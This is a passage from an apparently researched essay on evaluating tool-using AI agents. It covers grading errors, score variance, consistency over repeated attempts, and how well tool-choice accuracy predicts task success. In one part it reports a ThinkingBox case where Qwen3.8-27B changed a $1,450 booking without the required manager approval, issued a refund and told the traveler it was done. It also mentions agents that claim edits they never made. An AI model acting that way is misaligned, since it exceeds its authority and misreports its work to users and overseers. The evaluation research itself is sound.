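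The audit also has limits. It used one agent per benchmark, and a different agent would trigger different checks. It also introduces a competing benchmark, Tool-Veritas, which checks the final state first and uses a language model only for qualities such as the tone or clarity of a reply. The audit reports that Tool-Veritas's verdicts matched the experts' on 401 of 420 runs (95.5%), a higher rate than for any of the four audited benchmarks. But the tasks and models were different, and the audit doesn't treat the comparison as a ranking. Other evidence supports the general finding. *Iteratively improving public benchmarks* (Makeshift, 2026) reports that a Microsoft audit flagged 22 flawed tasks in two other benchmarks, DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 4.0.

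A small error rate can also distort a comparison, as the Tool-Veritas results show. The checks passed Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 66 of the 70 tasks and GPT-4o-mini on 58, but the experts passed them on 66 and 64, which narrows the gap from eight tasks to two. All six wrong verdicts for this pair marked successful GPT-4o-mini runs as failures, perhaps because its successful runs differed more often from what the checks were designed to accept.

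### The same test, run 23 times

A judge can also give different verdicts on similar work. The auditors ran all 95 LiveMCPBench tasks 23 times with the same agent and settings. Scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, a difference of 18 successful tasks, with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points.

This spread includes variation in both the agent and the judge. The agent started each task afresh in every run, so it could choose other tools or write another answer. For each task, the judge, a language model, first lists key points that a good run should cover, then grades the run against that list in a second call. The benchmark has steps written by people, but its default scorer uses them only if the model fails to produce a list. An agent could therefore do the same work twice and face stricter criteria the second time. To measure the judge's share of the spread, a tester would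 have to grade the same saved runs repeatedly.

If each of the 95 tasks independently had a 69.4% chance of passing, the standard deviation of the score would be √(0.694 × 0.306/95), or 4.7 points. A typical benchmark should vary less, because its easy tasks nearly always pass and its hardest ones nearly always fail. The observed standard deviation of 5.4 points is only an estimate from 23 runs, but it suggests that few tasks consistently passed or failed, or that something made tasks in the same run tend to pass or fail together.

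The standard deviation is also more useful than the 18.9-point spread, which tends to grow as testers add runs. With a standard deviation of 5.4 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 5.4 × √2, or 7.6 points. Two runs of the same agent would differ by more than 7.6 points about a third of the time, so a five-point lead in single runs is very weak evidence that one model is better than another.

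### One success and twenty in a row

Repeated runs can also show whether an agent is dependable. A company may care less whether its agent can process a refund than whether it does so correctly every time. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) measured this with ThinkingBox, a system Kundu presented for Microsoft in October 2026 in *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed*.

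ThinkingBox has 507 tasks at five fictional organizations: a shop, a hotel group, a car insurer, a bank and a consulting firm. Each attempt starts from the same records, in its own copy of the tools. The agent talks to a language model that plays a customer or employee and gives some details only when asked. Afterwards, a program compares the records with the expected ones. In the quiet-room task, the request must appear on the booking, and the support ticket must have the right resolution. If an agent says it has added the request but leaves the field empty, it fails.

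A run passes only if it meets every check. With each check c equal to 1 if met and 0 if not, the verdict is

V = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₘ.

On 30 tasks, a language model does at least one of the checks by answering a narrow question, such as whether the agent said that a quiet room was subject to availability. The checks on the other 477 tasks use only the records, so an agent that makes the right change but describes it wrongly would pass.

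Li, Ko and colleagues gave 18 models 20 attempts at every task. The table compares five of the models on the share of all attempts that passed, the share of tasks passed at least once and the share of tasks passed on all 20 attempts.

| Model | Single attempts passed | Tasks passed at least once in 20 | Tasks passed all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 25.2% |
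| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 45.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.3% | 7.5% |

These measures are usually called pass@1, pass@20 and pass^20. The last column is the share of tasks passed in all 20 attempts. The paper's own pass^20 figures are higher for most models because they average (C/20)²⁰ over the tasks, where C is the number of passes for each task. A task with 19 passes then contributes 0.36 instead of zero, and GPT-5.4's figure rises to 30.6%.

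Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 score too close to separate on single attempts, but Opus passed 241 tasks every time and GPT-5.4 only 128. The difference comes from how their successes are spread across tasks. A model with a 65% chance of passing each task would pass any given task 20 times in a row only 0.02% of the time. A model that always passed 65% of the tasks and never passed the rest would still score 65% for 20 in a row. Opus is closer to the second pattern, with its failures concentrated in fewer tasks. A company could route those tasks to a person, but this would help less with Kimi-K3, which fails occasionally on nearly every task.

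Passing a task twenty times in a row is a severe standard, since even an agent with a 99% chance of passing each attempt would meet it only 82% of the time. The share of tasks passed at least once is just as easy to misread, because retrying helps only if the company can recognize the successful attempt and undo the others. Some errors, such as a refund to the wrong customer, are hard to undo.

Other benchmarks show a similar drop over fewer attempts. In MCPMark, GPT-5 passed 52.6% of single attempts but passed all four attempts on 33.9% of tasks. On the CAR-bench leaderboard, GPT-5.2 scores slightly higher than Claude Opus 4.6 on single attempts (0.68 against 0.67) but lower when a task must be passed three times in a row (0.53 against 0.58).

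Training can improve an agent's consistency more than its average success rate. *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026) includes a task in which the agent may move a $1,450 hotel booking to another room type only with a manager's approval. Qwen3.8-27B made the change without approval in 15 of 20 attempts, refunded money and told the traveler it was done. After Microsoft trained the model on other tasks, using the check on the final records as the reward, it left the booking unchanged in all 20 attempts. Across the benchmark, single-attempt success rose from 51.7% to 60.8%, while the number of tasks passed on every attempt rose from 38 to 107.

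Anyone who saw only the conversation would probably have judged the hotel run a success, and such failures seem to be common in ThinkingBox. Across 12 models, 79,853 of 121,680 attempts failed. In 67% of the failures, the agent had changed some record, ended cleanly and received no error in its last tool reply. A grader that passed every run with those features would pass 53,697 failures and at most 41,827 successes, so fewer than half of its passes would be right.

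The team also sorted failures by type and classed 79.9% of them, averaged over 14 models, as "tool usage". This category covers any tool error, failed lookup or unmet precondition from which the agent didn't recover, and it takes priority when a run has several faults. The figure is therefore not the share of failures caused by choosing the wrong tool. A run in which the agent chose the right tool but typed a wrong booking number would often fall into the same category.

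ThinkingBox has weaknesses too. It excludes tasks with several defensible outcomes, which are common in real work, so each task has a single correct final state. The simulated user can also cause failures by inventing facts. Two language-model judges flagged 6.3% of the user's follow-up messages as unsupported, but human reviewers confirmed only about half of the flagged messages they sampled. The flagged share ranged from 0.4% in conversations with one model to 23.9% with another, so invented facts may affect some agents more than others.

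### What wrong verdicts do to a correlation

Suppose a team runs an agent on 200 tasks to find out whether its test of tool choice predicts task success. The agent chooses the right tool on 100 tasks and succeeds on 80 of them. It chooses the wrong tool on the other 100 and still succeeds on 20. Now suppose the grader gives the wrong verdict on a random 20% of tasks, the rate the auditors found for BFCL.

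| | Truly succeeded | Truly failed | Marked as success | Marked as failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right tool | 80 | 20 | 68 | 32 |
| Wrong tool | 20 | 80 | 32 | 68 |

Grading errors alone can lower the measured correlation between tool choice and success. Of the 100 cases with the right tool, 80 succeed. The grader marks 64 of those as successes, along with 4 of the 20 failures, for a total of 68. With the wrong tool, the true counts are reversed, and the grader marks 32 of 100 cases as successes. The correlation between two yes-or-no outcomes is the product of the two counts where they agree minus the product of the two where they disagree, all divided by the square root of the product of the row and column totals. The true correlation is (80 × 80 − 20 × 20)/10,000, or 0.60, and the measured one is (68 × 68 − 32 × 32)/10,000, or 0.36.

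When half the tasks truly succeed and a share e of the verdicts is wrong, at the same rate for successes and failures and regardless of tool choice, the general rule is

measured correlation = (1 − 2e) × true correlation.

At the error rates in the audit, a true correlation of 0.60 would appear as 0.48 on τ²-Bench Retail, 0.44 on MCP-Atlas and 0.23 on LiveMCPBench. A low correlation therefore isn't enough to show that the offline score is useless, because a poor grader may have lowered it.

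Real grading errors are not always random, and some raise the correlation. A grader that compares trajectories fails an agent for using an unexpected tool even if the task succeeds. Its verdicts agree with tool-choice scores partly because both penalize the same departures from the gold label. The two τ²-Bench cases lower the correlation, since one agent made every expected call and failed, while the other never called the return tool and passed.

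The rule also applies to comparing tasks, not to comparing models by their average scores. If a grader is wrong 20% of the time for every model, true success rates of 60% and 70% become 56% and 62%. The models stay in the same order and, apart from sampling noise, the correlation across models is unchanged, but noise can more easily hide the smaller gaps. Grading errors distort the comparison more when the error rate depends on the model, as it did for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o-mini on Tool-Veritas.

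A team can estimate the error rate e by having people review a random sample of verdicts, then correct the measured correlation by dividing it by 1 − 2e. With 20% errors, this brings a measured 0.36 back to 0.60 but raises a measured 0.05 only to 0.08. Even at LiveMCPBench's error rate, the 0.05 would rise only to 0.13, so random grading errors of this size could not hide a strong relationship.

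## How far the choice of tool determines the outcome of a task

Even with a perfect grader, tool-choice accuracy and end-to-end accuracy would differ, because a model can choose the gold-label tool and fail, or choose another tool and succeed. A team that expects the model with the higher tool-choice score to finish more tasks assumes that the gold-label tool gives a better chance of success than any other choice. It also assumes that the models are about equally good at everything after the choice, such as writing the arguments, recovering from errors and using the tool's reply. If the team also treats the score as an upper limit on success, it assumes that no other tool can do the job.

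### The two measures in one equation

Suppose that each task has one gold-label tool. Every success happens either with that tool or without it, so

P(success) = P(right tool) × P(success given right tool) + P(other tool) × P(success given other tool).

"Other tool" here includes calling no tool. P(right tool) is the tool-choice accuracy, which is the only quantity in the equation that a test of tool names measures.

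If only the gold-label tool can complete the task, the second product is zero and end-to-end accuracy can't exceed tool-choice accuracy. For example, if `merge_pull_request` is the only tool on the list that can merge a pull request, a model that chooses it on 90% of these requests can complete at most 90% of them. The April question, however, can also be answered with `search_issues`. End-to-end accuracy is higher than tool-choice accuracy whenever successes with other tools outnumber failures with the gold-label tool.

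High tool-choice accuracy does not guarantee any minimum rate of task success. For example, a model that calls `list_issues` for every question like the April one, and then reports the total given in the reply, scores 100% on tool choice but close to 0% on the tasks.

The equation also shows that, if the two success rates stay the same, each extra percentage point of tool-choice accuracy adds P(success given right tool) − P(success given other tool) points to end-to-end accuracy. With success rates of 80% and 20%, that is 0.6 points. But the success rates may change, because the tasks on which a model newly chooses the right tool may be harder than the rest. Suppose a model chooses the right tool on 80 of 100 tasks, completes 64 of those 80, and fails all 20 of the others. With a better tool description, it chooses correctly on ten more tasks, all with vague requests, and completes three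 of them. End-to-end accuracy rises from 64% to 67%. If the model had completed the new tasks at its old rate of 80%, accuracy would have reached 72%.

### A higher tool-choice score with fewer finished tasks

Consider two systems. System A chooses the right tool on 95% of tasks and completes 70% of those. System B chooses the right tool on only 88% but completes 85% of those. If no other tool works, their end-to-end accuracies are

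A: 0.95 × 0.70 = 66.5%
B: 0.88 × 0.85 = 74.8%.

B's task completion rate is 8.3 percentage points higher than A's, although its tool-choice accuracy is seven points lower. Even with perfect tool choice, A would complete only 70% of the tasks. B would still match A if its completion rate on tasks where it chose the right tool fell to 75.6%.

The result changes if other tools can also do the job. The table gives end-to-end accuracy under three assumptions about the tasks where a system doesn't choose the gold-label tool.

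| Success with another tool | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 66.5% | 74.8% |
| 60% of the time | 69.5% | 82.0% |
| As often as with the gold-label tool | 70.0% | 85.0% |

B gains more from the alternatives because it uses them on 12% of tasks, compared with 5% for A. In the last row, the choice of tool doesn't affect the outcome, and tool-choice accuracy measures only how often a model agrees with the person who wrote the labels.

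Once a model has chosen a tool, its success depends partly on the tool. In *MCP-Flow*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the same 13 weather requests with each of six weather servers. By its own grading, GPT-4o succeeded on 11 requests with the best server and three with the worst. It succeeded on five with United States Weather, by far the most popular of the six at 67,400 calls a month. That server covers only the United States, and one request was about Gweru in Zimbabwe. Thirteen requests are too few to rank the servers, but a test that counted any of them as a correct choice would hide large differences between them.

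### Why agents fail on MCP-Atlas

How much wrong tool choices matter in practice depends on how often they cause a task to fail. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Hertzberg and colleagues, 2026) has the largest set of diagnosed failures on real MCP servers. Its benchmark, built at the data company Scale AI, has 1,000 tasks that draw on 220 tools from 36 servers. A task typically takes three to six tool calls, usually to more than one server. The request never names a tool, and the agent chooses from a list of 10 to 25, several of which look plausible but aren't needed.

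In one task, a user wants the abstract of a 2024 paper by Jane Castleman on advertising controls, as well as the start date and locality of their own most engaging advertising campaign. The agent has 12 tools and needs three, one to search for papers and two to find and query a database in Notion.

The score depends only on the final answer, not on which tools the agent used. People broke each correct answer into factual claims, 4.7 per task on average, and a language model gives the agent's answer one point for each claim it covers and half a point for partial coverage. The agent passes if its average across the claims is at least 0.75. This grader also makes mistakes, as the audit of MCP-Atlas found. All the tasks only read data, so the results may not apply to jobs such as issuing refunds or editing records.

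In May 2026, Bandi and colleagues had results for 20 models, with pass rates from 40.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 82.2% for Meta's Muse Spark and a mean of 65.4%. For each failure, a language model compared the agent's trajectory with a reference and picked one primary cause from a list of 11. The table groups the causes of about 6,900 failures. The last column multiplies each group's share of failures by 34.6%, the mean failure rate across models.

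| Primary cause | Share of failures | Points lost by the average model |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding the task or misusing the results | 63.3% | 21.9 |
| Wrong arguments, or a tool error the agent didn't recover from | 17.2% | 6.0 |
| No tool call | 10.5% | 3.6 |
| Wrong tool | 9.0% | 3.1 |

The first row covers mistakes such as averaging the wrong column, reading the wrong record, ignoring a condition in the request, or answering after finding only half of what the user wanted. A test that checks only tool names would catch none of these. It would catch some of the missing calls, but missing calls and wrong tools together make up less than a fifth of the failures.

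Wrong tool choices account for roughly 1.6 percentage points of Muse Spark's 17.8% failure rate and roughly 5.7 points of Claude Haiku 4.5's 59.8%. They therefore explain only about four of the 42 points between the two models' pass rates.

These conversions depend on an automated diagnosis. In the first version of the study, the language model agreed with the majority of three people on 78 of 100 failures, but it was choosing from only four broad categories, which is presumably easier than choosing from 11.

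Assigning each failure one primary cause also requires some arbitrary decisions. In the advertising task, one agent found the paper, then looked for the campaign data on a server that stores notes. It found only information about a construction company and told the user the data wasn't available, without trying Notion. Bandi and colleagues class this as choosing the wrong tool, but it would fit just as well under stopping too early. Even if the true share of wrong-tool failures were twice as high, Muse Spark would lose 3.2 points to them instead of 1.6, still a small part of the 17.8 points it loses.

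The short tool lists probably make wrong choices rarer than in products with hundreds of tools, and so understate the effect of tool choice in those products. However, the points in the table overstate what better tool choice could recover, because an agent that had picked the right tool might still have misread the tool's reply.

The shares also can't be converted into tool-choice accuracies, because the diagnosis covers only failed tasks. Suppose two agents each fail 200 of 1,000 tasks, 18 of them because of a wrong tool. The first agent chose a wrong tool only on those 18 tasks, while the second chose a wrong tool on 200 tasks but recovered on 182 of them. Their tool-choice accuracies are 98.2% and 80%, yet wrong tools lower both agents' success rates by 1.8 percentage points. To measure how well tool choice predicts success, a team also has to count the wrong choices in successful runs.

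### How the first version of MCP-Atlas differs

The study's first version, which tested 13 models and had a top score of 62.3% (Claude Opus 4.5), attributes 56.7% of the average model's failures to "tool usage". That category consists of calling no tools (36.0%), wrong parameters (14.2%) and missing calls (6.5%). It has no separate entry for choosing the wrong tool, so the 56.7% doesn't show how often tool choice caused a failure. The breakdown for coding tasks has no such entry either. Tool usage made up 71.0% of failures on those tasks, and calling no tools and wrong parameters account for 69.5 of those 71 points.

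The share of failures in which the model called no tool fell from 36.0% to 10.5% in the later version. The newer models are stronger, but the test also changed. The first version ran every model through the same simple client, while the later one uses each provider's recommended method of calling tools and a newer model as judge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 43.8% to 59.5% between the versions and Gemini 3 Pro from 54.1% to 70.3%, so some of the early "no tools called" failures may have come from the test setup rather than the models.

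Stronger models have come out since May 2026. If choosing the wrong tool still causes 9% of failures, a model that fails 10% of tasks fails only 0.9% of all tasks for that reason. Even a perfect test of tool choice could then do very little to distinguish that model from competing ones.

### Calling the tool and ignoring the reply

MCP-Atlas tasks are long and can go wrong in many ways. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) isolates what happens right after a single call. In 750 of its 1,000 tasks, the model needs a tool, and a mock tool returns a value that differs from what the model probably learned in training. For example, the tool might return a share price of $247.83 when the model probably learned a price of about $180. A model that calls the tool and then answers $180 has made the right call but still given the wrong answer.

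A program and two language models label each response by majority vote, according to whether the agent skipped the tool, ignored the tool's reply, invented details that weren't in the reply, or used the reply cleanly. The two language models are told to count a call to an unexpected tool as a skip, so the share of tasks without a skip is close to tool-choice accuracy. The table splits the clean-use rate into that share and the rate of clean use after a call.

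| Model | Called the tool | Used the reply cleanly, if called | Clean use overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 88.2% | 97.9% | 86.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 80.1% | 99.0% | 79.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 85.8% | 92.2% | 79.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.5% | 91.3% | 65.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.4% | 59.6% | 47.3% |

The reversal actually occurs between the two small models at the bottom. Llama-3.1-8B called the tool more often than Qwen2.5-7B, but its clean-use rate was 18 points lower because it ignored the reply on 30.4% of the tasks. With about 750 tasks per model, both differences are too large to be chance. Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4 Mini reached almost the same overall result, but a test of tool choice alone would put GPT-5.4 Mini nearly six points ahead.

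Llama-3.1-8B's tool calls are weak evidence of good judgment, because it also called a tool on 98.4% of the 250 tasks that didn't need one.

*ToolFailBench* also contains some of the best evidence in favor of tool-choice tests. On average, the 19 models failed 19.3% of the tasks by skipping the tool and 5.7% by ignoring its reply or inventing details. Apart from the two Llama models, every model used the reply cleanly in 91% to 99% of the cases where it called the tool. Among these 17 models, the correlation between how often a model calls the tool and how often it uses the reply cleanly across all tasks is 0.93, though some correlation is inevitable because clean use requires a call. Adding the two Llama models lowers the correlation to 0.63. A team that had checked its offline score on the 17 models would have had good reason to trust it, but would then have misjudged Llama-3.1-8B.

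The tasks explain much of the difference from MCP-Atlas. A *ToolFailBench* task takes one call, and the model mostly has to copy a value from a short reply. The finance instructions state in capital letters that the tool's reply is the truth. Little can go wrong after the call, so most outcomes depend on the call. But the rate at which models ignored the reply still varied by subject. According to the program's labels, the median among the 17 models was 12.2% in finance and 0.7% in cybersecurity. Soni suggests that models may have stronger expectations about share prices and similar figures, which compete with the tool's reply.

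### Right answers with the wrong set of tools

*TRAJECT-Bench* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on success with tools other than the gold-label ones. The benchmark has 5,670 requests and 1,228 executable tools. It scores separately whether the model used exactly the reference tools, whether the arguments match and whether the final answer is right. The order of the tools also matters in tasks where each call depends on the last, but the main results don't score it separately.

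Many tasks have a simple wording, which states the actions the user needs and their details, and a hard wording, which only implies them. For example, a user might ask for a hotel with a good record instead of asking the agent to sort hotels by review score. The table compares three models on the hard wording, for tasks whose tool calls don't depend on each other.

| Model | Exactly the reference tools | Arguments match | Right answer |
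|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | 44.5% | 79.4% | 51.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21.6% | 66.6% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.5% | 62.6% | 38.0% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash chose tools and arguments more accurately than GPT-5 mini but answered far fewer tasks correctly. All ten models tested gave the correct answer more often than they used the exact reference set of tools. GPT-5 mini answered 38.0% of the tasks correctly but matched the reference set in only 15.5%, so it must have answered at least 22.5% of the tasks, or 59% of those it got right, with a different set of tools.

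The mismatch between tool choice and correct answers is even larger when a search step picks which tools the model sees. With one search method, Claude 4 saw 20 tools per request, which included on average 58.5% of the ones it needed. It used exactly the reference tools on 3.1% of the hard tasks but gave the right answer on 26.4%.

These successes are surprising because He and colleagues removed tools that duplicated each other, so that each task would have one clear reference. They arise partly because exact matching penalizes harmless extra calls. For example, when a user asked about an airport in Zurich, one model also fetched a list of every airport code in the world. Models may also have known some answers without needing the tools, and the language model that judged the answers may have been lenient. Whichever explanations apply, the success rate here can be higher than the rate of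 exact matches with the reference tools.

Across the ten models, exact matches with the reference tools still correlate with right answers, at 0.97 on the simple wording and 0.85 on the hard one. A tester could use exact matches to separate strong models from weak ones, but not to choose between Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini.

Tool-choice scores can also mislead a team about a change to a single agent. He and colleagues also ran two Claude models with ReAct, which alternates reasoning and tool calls. On the hard wording, Claude 3.7's exact matches rose from 13.5% to 18.6% and its right answers from 24.6% to 30.7%. Claude 4's exact matches also rose, from 44.5% to 46.3%, but its right answers fell from 51.7% to 41.8%. A team that measured only tool choice would have adopted ReAct for Claude 4 despite that drop. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may use ReAct better,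 but the mismatch between the two measures doesn't depend on how strong the models are.

### The evidence that matching calls agrees with running them

One argument for tests that don't run calls is that running a call may add little if comparing it with a gold call gives the same verdict. *MCP-Flow* uses BFCL's structural matching for this reason. It cites BFCL as finding a strong alignment between this matching and execution results, but gives no figure. The claim concerns whole calls, including their arguments, rather than tool names alone.

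In 2024, BFCL compared the structure of calls on one group of requests and ran the calls on another, as *APIGen* (2024) describes, so its scores give a rough idea of how closely the two methods agree. IBM's *Granite-Function Calling Model* (2024) reports similar scores, 84.1% for structure and 86.5% for execution. *ChatGLM* (2024) reports a wider gap for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with 59.3% for structure and 70.0% for execution. In *Granite Code Models* (2024), Granite-8B-Code-Instruct beats CodeLlama-7B-Instruct on both, but its lead is 22% on structure and 14% on execution.

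The two groups contain different requests, so these scores can't show how often a call that matches the gold call also runs correctly. To measure this, a tester would have to apply both methods to the same calls and count the disagreements. The execution scores also contain errors. *Granite-Function Calling Model* describes one group of executed calls as brittle because some services were unavailable or limited the number of calls.

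Even perfect agreement would cover only part of a task, because BFCL's execution test for single calls checks what a call returns but doesn't check how the agent uses the result.

Evidence for matching whole calls does not carry over to matching tool names. *MCP-Flow* reports both measures on the same requests, with ten tools to choose from. On requests for tools that also appear in its training data, ToolACE-8B named the right tool 89.4% of the time and Qwen3-8B 83.6%, but ToolACE-8B got the whole call right on 45.6% of the requests and Qwen3-8B on 59.6%. If whole-call matching tracks execution, choosing between these models by tool-name accuracy would have meant choosing the wrong one.

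The strongest support for offline tests comes from an experiment in which better tool calls led agents to finish more tasks. *MCP-Flow* trained small models to write single tool calls, then had one of them write the first call for other agents on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that take several web searches. The agents continued on their own after that call. The table shows how many of 103 questions each agent answered correctly.

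| Agent's model | Without the supplied call | With the supplied call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 11 | 22 |
| GPT-4o | 30 | 35 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 57 | 59 |

The gains of two and five questions could easily be chance, but the doubling for Qwen3-4B is less likely to be. Training on single calls can therefore improve the outcome of longer tasks, at least for a weak model. It is less clear how much of the gain came from choosing better tools, because the trained model also wrote the arguments, helped the agents avoid servers that weren't working, and got them to search. Without it, Qwen3 and GPT-4o often tried to answer from memory.

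## Tasks that need several calls in a row

Many tasks take a chain of calls in which each call depends on the replies to earlier ones. A team with only a one-step score, such as the one from GitHub's single-call pipeline, has to guess how the model will do on these chains. The obvious way is to multiply the accuracies of the individual calls. By that estimate, a model that gets each call right 95% of the time should get six in a row right about 74% of the time (0.95⁶).

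Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) state the two assumptions behind this calculation in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. Accuracy is the same at every step regardless of what happened earlier, and the agent never corrects a mistake, so one wrong call fails the task. Under these assumptions, the chance of success falls to one half after ln 0.5 / ln p steps, where p is the accuracy per step. That is about 14 steps when p is 0.95 and 69 when it is 0.99, so a gain of four points in accuracy per step would let a model handle tasks about five times as long with the same chance of success.

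Per-step accuracy has to count the arguments as well as the choice of tool. If a model picks the right tool 95% of the time but fills in the arguments correctly on only 90% of those calls, its chance of getting six calls in a row right is about 39%, assuming errors are independent across steps.

### Why the product can be too low or too high

Suppose a model that gets 95% of calls right attempts 100 tasks of six calls each. It makes 600 calls, 30 of them wrong. The number of tasks without errors could be as low as 70, if every wrong call falls in a different task, or as high as 95, if all 30 fall in the same five tasks. Multiplying the accuracy of the six calls (0.95^6) gives about 74 because it assumes that errors are independent of each other.

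Errors usually cluster, since some tasks are harder than others and one mistake often leads to more. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) notes that if failures cluster by session, agents complete more chains than the product of the steps' success rates predicts. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) shows how far off the product can be, using an agent whose two steps each succeed half the time, depending on a single coin flip. The product is 25%, but the agent completes half its tasks if both steps succeed on heads, and none if one needs heads and the other tails.

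The exact probability that every call in a sequence is right equals the probability that the first is right, multiplied by the probability that the second is right given that the first was, and so on. A test of single requests doesn't measure these conditional probabilities.

The product can also be too high, because a call may be harder inside a long task than on its own. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, ran four experiments with two open models on a task whose steps a program could check. When Zhao doubled the number of steps, accuracy on the first steps, which both versions shared, fell every time. The longer version also put longer lists in the prompt, and these seem to account for the largest part of the drop.

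A team can't avoid this problem by estimating the error rate from results on whole tasks of different lengths. Zhao shows that the error rate can seem to fall in those results as a task goes on, even if it is constant within every task, because the hard tasks fail early and mostly easy ones remain.

### Supplied history and own history

A tester can score the later calls in a chain in two ways. With supplied history, often called teacher forcing, the model gets the correct earlier calls and replies and predicts only the next call. With own history, often called free running, the model continues from the results of its own earlier calls, including any mistakes.

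For example, an agent that has to cancel an order might look up the customer, list that customer's orders and then cancel one. If it looks up the wrong customer, a tester using supplied history replaces the mistake, so the agent sees the right customer's orders and can still score two out of three. With own history, the agent sees someone else's orders and may cancel one of them. Supplied history takes fewer resources because the tester needs only stored trajectories and doesn't have to run any tools.

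In *TRACER*, Kher, DK and colleagues (2026) tested one system with supplied history and with own history. The system shortens the tool list at each step by looking up which tools successful agents called after the same sequence of calls. With supplied history, showing GPT-5.4 only five of 128 retail and telecom tools at a time raised its tool-choice accuracy from 57.2% to 61.9%. With own history, GPT-5.4 needed a longer shortlist just to match its success rate with the full list (58.3% against 58.2%). Across three sizes of tool set and four lengths of shortlist, it did worse with the shortlist than with the full list in eight of 12 cases, mostly by small margins.

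The likely reason is that one wrong call puts the agent on a sequence that no successful agent followed, so *TRACER* has nothing to look up and falls back on a much weaker search. It used this fallback on about 13% of steps when the history was supplied, and on about 37% when the agent worked from its own history.

With the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, by contrast, tool-choice accuracy on the same 128 tools rose by at most four points, while task success rose by about 14 to 15. The supplied-history score therefore understated the benefit for this model, although it had overstated it for the other.

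In *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*, Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) measured more directly how much a model's own mistakes reduce its accuracy. They gave five open-weight models artificial chains of one to eight calls. Each tool used constants hidden from the model to turn one whole number into another. The model had to choose the next tool by whether the latest number was odd or even, and pass that number on. A wrong choice therefore produced a wrong number, which could change the right choice at the next step. The table shows the share of correct calls for llama-3.1-8b, the only model that attempted chains of eight.

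| Calls in the chain | Supplied history | Own history | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% | 0% |
| 2 | 69.2% | 59.2% | 14.5% |
| 4 | 60.0% | 36.5% | 39.1% |
| 6 | 57.2% | 17.9% | 68.6% |
| 8 | 54.3% | 17.4% | 68.0% |

The loss is the proportion of supplied-history accuracy that disappears when the model has to continue from its own earlier calls, including any mistakes. In chains of six calls, accuracy was 0.572 with supplied history and 0.179 with the model's own, a loss of 69%. Both accuracies are the share of individual calls that were correct, rather than the share of chains completed without an error. If the model got each call right with probability 0.572, independently of the others, it would complete fewer than 4% of the six-call chains without an error.

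Not every model lost accuracy this way. With its own history, qwen3.6-27b made no errors in 298 calls, in chains of up to six, so a steep decline over six calls isn't inevitable. The model may still make occasional errors. A model with a true error rate of 1% would have a 5% chance of making no errors in 298 calls, and it would fail about 6% of six-call chains.

The samples are small. Llama-3.3-70b attempted only 12 chains of six calls and lost 19%, with an 89% interval from 6% to 35%. It had shown no loss in chains of four, but six of its seven errors there came on the last call, where they could not affect later calls. The tasks are also far from real work, where arguments give a model many more ways to go wrong. Here the only argument was a copy of the latest number, and when the history was correct, all 389 errors were wrong tools.

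### Scoring calls after the agent has left the gold trajectory

Noorain and colleagues also wanted to estimate how much an earlier error lowers a model's accuracy and how often a model recovers from one. They found that their scoring rule determined both results regardless of what the models did.

Suppose, for example, that the rule is to call tool A on even numbers and tool B on odd ones, and the model starts with 14.

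1. The gold trajectory calls A with 14, gets 31, and then calls B with 31.
2. The model calls B with 14 by mistake and gets 58.
3. Since 58 is even, the model now calls A with 58, which is exactly what the rule requires.
4. The scorer expects B with 31, so it marks this call wrong too.

To match the gold trajectory again, the model would have to write 31, a number it has never seen and can't work out. The same applies at every later step. In the study, none of the 869 calls that followed an error counted as correct. None of the 580 wrong calls that were followed by another call led back to the gold trajectory, and about 0.006 would have done so by chance. A model would get the same score whether it corrected a fifth of its mistakes or none.

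Much of the 69% loss therefore comes from the scoring rule. If a model got each call right 57.2% of the time and lost credit for everything after its first error, it would average 21% over six calls, not far above the 17.9% in the table. Fitting a statistical model does not reveal this. Noorain and colleagues fitted one that estimated the damage from an earlier error at 0.92 and 0.73, although the scoring rule fixed it at 1, and the fit passed the standard checks.

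Scoring each call against the state the agent actually holds fixes this. In the example, calling A with 58 would count as correct. Noorain and colleagues applied this scoring to the responses they had already stored, so it required no new model calls. For llama-3.1-8b, accuracy was 15% lower after an error than before one, instead of 100% lower. For allam-2-7b, it was 32% lower. Both intervals are wide (2% to 27% and 7% to 50%), but the results suggest that the models mostly kept applying the rule as before, but to the wrong number.

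When calls are scored by state, the right call depends on the state the agent has reached. The tester must therefore work out the correct continuation from every state an agent might reach, and results from different systems become harder to compare. A high score also no longer shows that the agent completed the task, because an agent can carry a wrong number through to the end while handling every later step correctly. The tester still has to check the final result to learn whether the agent corrected the error.

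The problem is less severe when an agent can find the right value later. An agent that looks up the wrong customer can search again and pass a check of the final state, but it will still fail a comparison with a reference trajectory.

Some of the remaining loss may come from seeing earlier mistakes in the history. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running sum over many turns and scored each update against the model's own previous total. They then rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong. The more wrong answers a model saw, the less accurate it was at turn 100, and even models with more than 200 billion parameters showed this effect. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show it, even when every earlier answer was wrong. With tools, a model may copy an earlier error instead of following the tool's description. *When History Lies* (2026)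 gives the example of a model repeating the argument name `paymentId` from a failed call when the tool expects `payment_id`.

### How often agents repair their mistakes

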